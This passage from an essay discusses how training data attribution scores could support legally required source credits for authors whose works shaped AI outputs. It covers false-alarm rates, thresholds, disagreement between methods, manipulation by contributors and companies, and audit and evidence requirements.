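where z(p) is the number of standard deviations above average that a result exceeds with probability p. With a miss rate of 20 percent, a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent requires μ = 3.09 + 0.84 = 3.9, and a rate of 4 in a million requires 4.47 + 0.84 = 5.3. An effect about a third larger relative to the noise would be enough, as would an average over nearly twice as many training runs. But averaging would not help a method that mistakes decoys for sources in every run.

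### What a score adds to other evidence

An expert could easily mislead a court by describing a 0.1 percent false-alarm rate as 99.9 percent certainty. In the example, a named author has only a 0.4 percent chance of being a true source, because there are so many other authors to flag by mistake. The general rule is

odds after the test = odds before the test × (detection rate ÷ false-alarm rate)

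Here the ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.001, so a positive result multiplies the odds by 800. That is strong evidence, but an author picked at random starts with odds of only 5 to 999,995.

If the poem contains an unusual phrase from her novel, and this narrows the field to 100 equally likely candidates, the same positive result raises her chance to 89 percent. In most civil cases, a claimant has to show that her claim is more likely true than not. The result meets that standard only if other evidence has already narrowed the field to about 800 candidates or fewer. Filing a claim doesn't narrow the field, because an author who checks thousands of outputs will eventually find one that scores highly by chance.

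Wührl and colleagues observe that when companies do not cooperate, creators have to discover the use of their work, prove it and take legal action themselves. An author can point to a phrase or a prompt, but she cannot calculate a score without the model. The law could therefore divide the burden of proof by requiring her to give a specific reason for suspicion and then requiring the company to test the claim. If the company has lost its records, a court could presume that her works were in the training data. It should be more cautious about presuming that they influenced the output, because that could credit the wrong author.

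### How many names, and when to name nobody

A rule that always names the ten highest-scoring authors is simple, but it names ten people even when nobody's work had much effect. If an output has only five true sources, at least half the names are wrong. Requiring a minimum score avoids this problem but can produce a very long list, so a statute would probably need both a minimum and a cap.

The minimum should apply to the size of the effect as well as its certainty. With enough training runs, a company could prove beyond doubt that an author's works made an output 1 percent more likely, but an effect that small would hardly justify a credit. A legislature might set the minimum at 1 on the scale where 1 means that the author's works made the output twice as likely. Scores that only rank works, such as TrackStar's, cannot show whether an author has reached this minimum.

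If too many authors pass the threshold, Wührl and colleagues suggest crediting only relatively rare elements of an output, preferring the oldest source, and giving more weight to works that share more of their context with the output. If too many candidates still remain, they would draw names at random. Preferring the oldest source discourages copying, but dates are easy to falsify, and the company may never have trained on the original. A random draw treats authors equally over many outputs, but drawing ten names from the list of 1,004 would include a true source only about once in 25 outputs.

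The statute should also let a company report that it found no identifiable source. Otherwise the company would have to invent one whenever influence is spread over thousands of works. But this option gives companies a reason to use an insensitive test. Suppose five works shaped an output. A test that independently detects each source 80 percent of the time will miss all five only 0.03 percent of the time. If it detects each source 10 percent of the time, it will miss all five 59 percent of the time. A company should therefore have to show that its test usually finds sources when they exist. The notice should state only that no author passed the test, because the test may have missed authors whose work shaped the output.

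### How a false credit wrongs an author

A novelist who has refused to license her books to AI companies may see her name listed among the sources of a chatbot's story. Readers could reasonably conclude that she had licensed them. Even if the notice states that she neither wrote nor endorsed the story, it still makes a false claim about her connection with it.

Existing American law might not help an author who is falsely credited as a source. The federal right to object to a false credit does not protect novelists, and it might not cover false statements about sources even for painters. A false endorsement claim would be harder to win if the credit notice expressly denied any endorsement. A statute that creates source credits should therefore let authors have false ones removed without proving financial loss.

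The threshold should reflect how serious this harm is. If a legislature considers one false name as bad as k missing ones, the company should name an author only when the probability that she is a true source exceeds

k ÷ (k + 1)

For k = 9, that is 90 percent. With the test in the example, other evidence would have to narrow the field to about 90 candidates instead of 800.

### Choosing the method that gives the right answer

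The same author may meet the threshold in one training run and miss it in another. Panda and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits in two orders that differed only in the positions of two images. One image received a high influence score in one order and a much lower score in the other.

Results differ even more between methods. Schoenegger and Roth compared 12 methods, using random pairs of training documents to test whether one method's scores could predict which document another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75 percent only between methods of the same family, such as two that use gradients. Between families, it exceeded 65 percent only between methods based on shared words and those based on text embeddings. The pattern was similar across models, so it is probably not specific to one of them.

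The risk of bad-faith selection, which Schoenegger and Roth raise, could be serious. If the 12 methods made independent errors, each with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, an author who had no influence would pass at least one of them 1.2 percent of the time. About 12,000 of the million authors could then find an expert report to support a false claim. A company could find a report to deny a true claim even more easily. If each method misses 20 percent of true sources, there is a 93 percent chance that at least one of the 12 misses a particular author. Real methods share some errors, which would lower both figures.

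The simplest protection is to fix the method before a dispute arises. A statute could also require two methods to agree. If the methods' errors were independent, the false-alarm rate would fall from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million, leaving one wrong name, while detection would fall from 80 to 64 percent. About three-quarters of the names would be right. Two gradient-based methods would probably do worse, because they are likely to make errors on the same works.

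Two attribution methods can each give consistent results and still disagree about which training items mattered, so consistency can't substitute for agreement between methods. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) tested attribution on models that make predictions from tables of data. Grouping the training items by source made each method's results slightly more consistent across training runs and checkpoints, raising the stability score for influence functions from 0.85 to 0.91.

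### How contributors and companies can move the scores

If a company names whoever wrote the ten highest-scoring files, someone who uploads ten copies of a popular poem could take all ten places. Grouping copies prevents this, but contributors can also cheat without copying anything. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) gives an example with two contributors whose data are useless unless combined. The Shapley value gives each one half. If one contributor divides her data between two false names, and the model needs all three parts, each name gets a third and she collects two-thirds. Burnat and Davidson prove that no payment rule can give every registered name its exact Shapley value and also prevent people from gaining by registering more names.

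Their remedy is to calculate the values for groups of similar items instead of for names. In tests with exact and near duplicates, this reduced a cheat's payment from 1.74 times the honest amount to 0.96 times. Grouping cannot link false names that hold quite different works, so the company would need other evidence for those, such as account records or identity checks. A registration fee would also discourage extra names. In the example, a second name brings in an extra sixth of the total and a third name only a twelfth, so a fee of one-tenth of the total would make the third unprofitable. With public credits, however, an honest author who publishes under three pen names could fall below the minimum score under each.

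Contributors can also alter the works themselves. *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (2024) reports tests in which an attacker who controlled about 1 percent of the training data increased their share of the payments by a factor of 2 to 8.

The company has even more control, because it trains the model. *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* (2024) presents algorithms that change the influence scores of chosen training items. In *FU-AUTHOR* (2026), Keating, Torp and colleagues show that ordinary training steps can have a similar effect even if an independent body calculates the scores from the real model and data. They trained a very small model on 20 books and treated 15 of them as works whose authors were owed money. They divided the payment for each traced character of output equally among the 1,000 highest-scoring training passages. They then trained the model further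 on the 15 books while making it partly unlearn the other five.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Authors' share of each dollar, using TRAK | $0.72 | $0.26 |
| Authors' share, using LoGra, another gradient-based method | $0.72 | $0.60 |
| How often a language model matched the output to the right book | 67% | 82% |
| Accuracy at predicting unseen text from the authors' books | 68% | 48% |

The likely reason is that a model produces small gradients for text it has learned well and large ones for text it has been made to forget. This would explain why the scores shifted toward the five free books while the output sounded more like the other authors. But the model also became much worse at predicting the authors' text, which would be a drawback for a company using this trick. Keating and colleagues have not yet shown that the trick works on large models. A milder version, only training the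 model further on the authors' books, reduced their TRAK share by 9 percent. A company might do that for legitimate reasons and unintentionally push an author below the threshold.

Scores can be unfair even when nobody manipulates them. Suppose each word of a 100-word poem scores 0.01 and each word of a 100,000-word novel scores 0.0001. If the company adds up the word scores, the novel gets 10 and the poem gets 1. If it averages them, the novel gets 0.0001 and the poem gets 0.01. Some methods compare only the directions of gradients so that long texts don't score highly just because of their length, but this can exaggerate the importance of very short texts.

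A text's format can also affect its attribution score. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) wrote questions from five collections in seven answer formats. The corrected similarity between gradients was about 0.4 when the answers had the same format, even if the questions were unrelated, and near zero when the same questions were in different kinds of format. If a chatbot answers in the style of a quiz, an author of quizzes might therefore outrank the historian whose book explains the fact. The format may have influenced the output, but a reader would probably assume the credit was for the fact.

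### Who could check a score

| Who is checking | What they have | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | The model, its training data and records | Calculate any score and retrain without an author's works |
| An auditor with legal access | The same materials, usually with less computing power | Recalculate scores, run tests with known answers and repeat some retraining |
| An outsider with the data but not the model | The training data and perhaps the model's general design | Train a stand-in model and calculate scores on that |
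| An outsider with neither | The outputs | Look for resemblance or memorized passages |

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, tested stand-in models by calculating TRAK scores on them and comparing the scores with the results of retraining the real model. When the real model was GPT-2, its own scores had a correlation of 0.169 with those results, compared with 0.165 for scores from a version two-thirds its size. A stand-in with a different design could do much worse. For an image classifier, the correlation fell from 0.32 to 0.05 when the stand-in was a simple logistic regression.

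So an outsider who knows the design can do almost as well as the developer, but for GPT-2 the developer's own scores were poor. In another test, scores from a copy of GPT-2 not yet trained on the texts did slightly better than scores from the trained model (0.182 against 0.161). Such scores may reflect how the texts relate to one another more than what a particular model learned from them. The outsider also needs the training data. Zhang and colleagues assume the data is available, partly because of transparency laws, but the European AI Act requires only a summary of it.

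An auditor with access still has to catch a dishonest developer without repeating all the work. In *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution*, Karchmer, Pawelczyk and Neel (2025) point out that a developer could halve every score to halve its payments. The auditor might retrain the model on a few random subsets of the training data and find that the scores predict the results with an average squared error of 0.22. That could look acceptable if the auditor doesn't know that honest scores would have had an error of only 0.022.

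Their solution is to compare the company's error with the lowest error any set of additive scores could achieve, which the auditor can estimate without calculating those scores. The number of retraining runs needed does not depend on the size of the training set, but it grows with 1/ε², where ε is the excess error the auditor will tolerate. This check protects authors as a group better than individually. If each random subset includes every work with a probability of one half, changing one author's score by 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the error. To catch that change, ε must be below 0.01, so the auditor needs at least 10,000 runs multiplied by a constant. An auditor could perhaps retrain a small model that many times, but not a commercial one.

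### A minimum evidence file

A company that names an author, or rejects her claim, should be able to produce a file containing at least the following:

1. The definition of influence, including which works and copies count as the author's and how large an effect earns a credit.
2. The method, with every setting that can change the ranking, and proof that the company chose it before the dispute.
3. Detection and false-alarm rates measured on the same model, for the same kind of output.
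4. Agreement between training runs and agreement between methods, reported separately.
5. For disputed cases, the result of a removal test.

Accuracy can change sharply with the wording, so the kind of output matters. In the *DataDignity* tests, recall was about 77 percent for plain questions but 24 to 57 percent when the researchers substituted synonyms. A company that reported only the figure for plain questions would greatly overstate its ability to trace a paraphrase.

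The company could measure false alarms by scoring works it never used in training, such as books published afterward. Their true influence is zero, so any that pass the threshold are false alarms. If N such tests produce no false alarms, the company can be about 95 percent confident that the rate is below 3/N. Supporting a rate below 4 in a million would therefore take 750,000 tests. The company could score 7,500 new books against each of 100 outputs, although the results would not be fully independent. It should also compare works of similar length and form, since a single threshold might suit novels but produce many false alarms among short poems. The file should include scores from before and after each later stage of training, to help an auditor detect the kind of shift that Keating and colleagues produced.

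The removal test could follow Sindlinger and colleagues, who trained models in pairs and started both models in each pair from the same parameters. In a dispute, the company would remove the author's works and all known copies, repeat the comparison with several random seeds, and compare the effect with that of removing similar works by other people. If nine pairs of runs gave an average drop of 1.6 on the scale where 1 means twice as likely, with a standard deviation of 0.6, the 95 percent confidence interval would be about 1.1 to 2.1, and the author would pass a minimum of 1. With the same average and standard deviation from only three pairs, the interval would be 0.1 to 3.1, which spans the minimum, so the company could not justify either naming her or rejecting her claim.

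The statute should also specify what happens when a removal test would cost too much, as it probably would for the main training of a large model. Requiring the credit anyway would name authors whose influence hasn't been proven, while rejecting the claim would favor companies whose models cost the most to retrain. A reasonable compromise would withhold the public credit but give the author the rest of the file, which she could use to negotiate a license.
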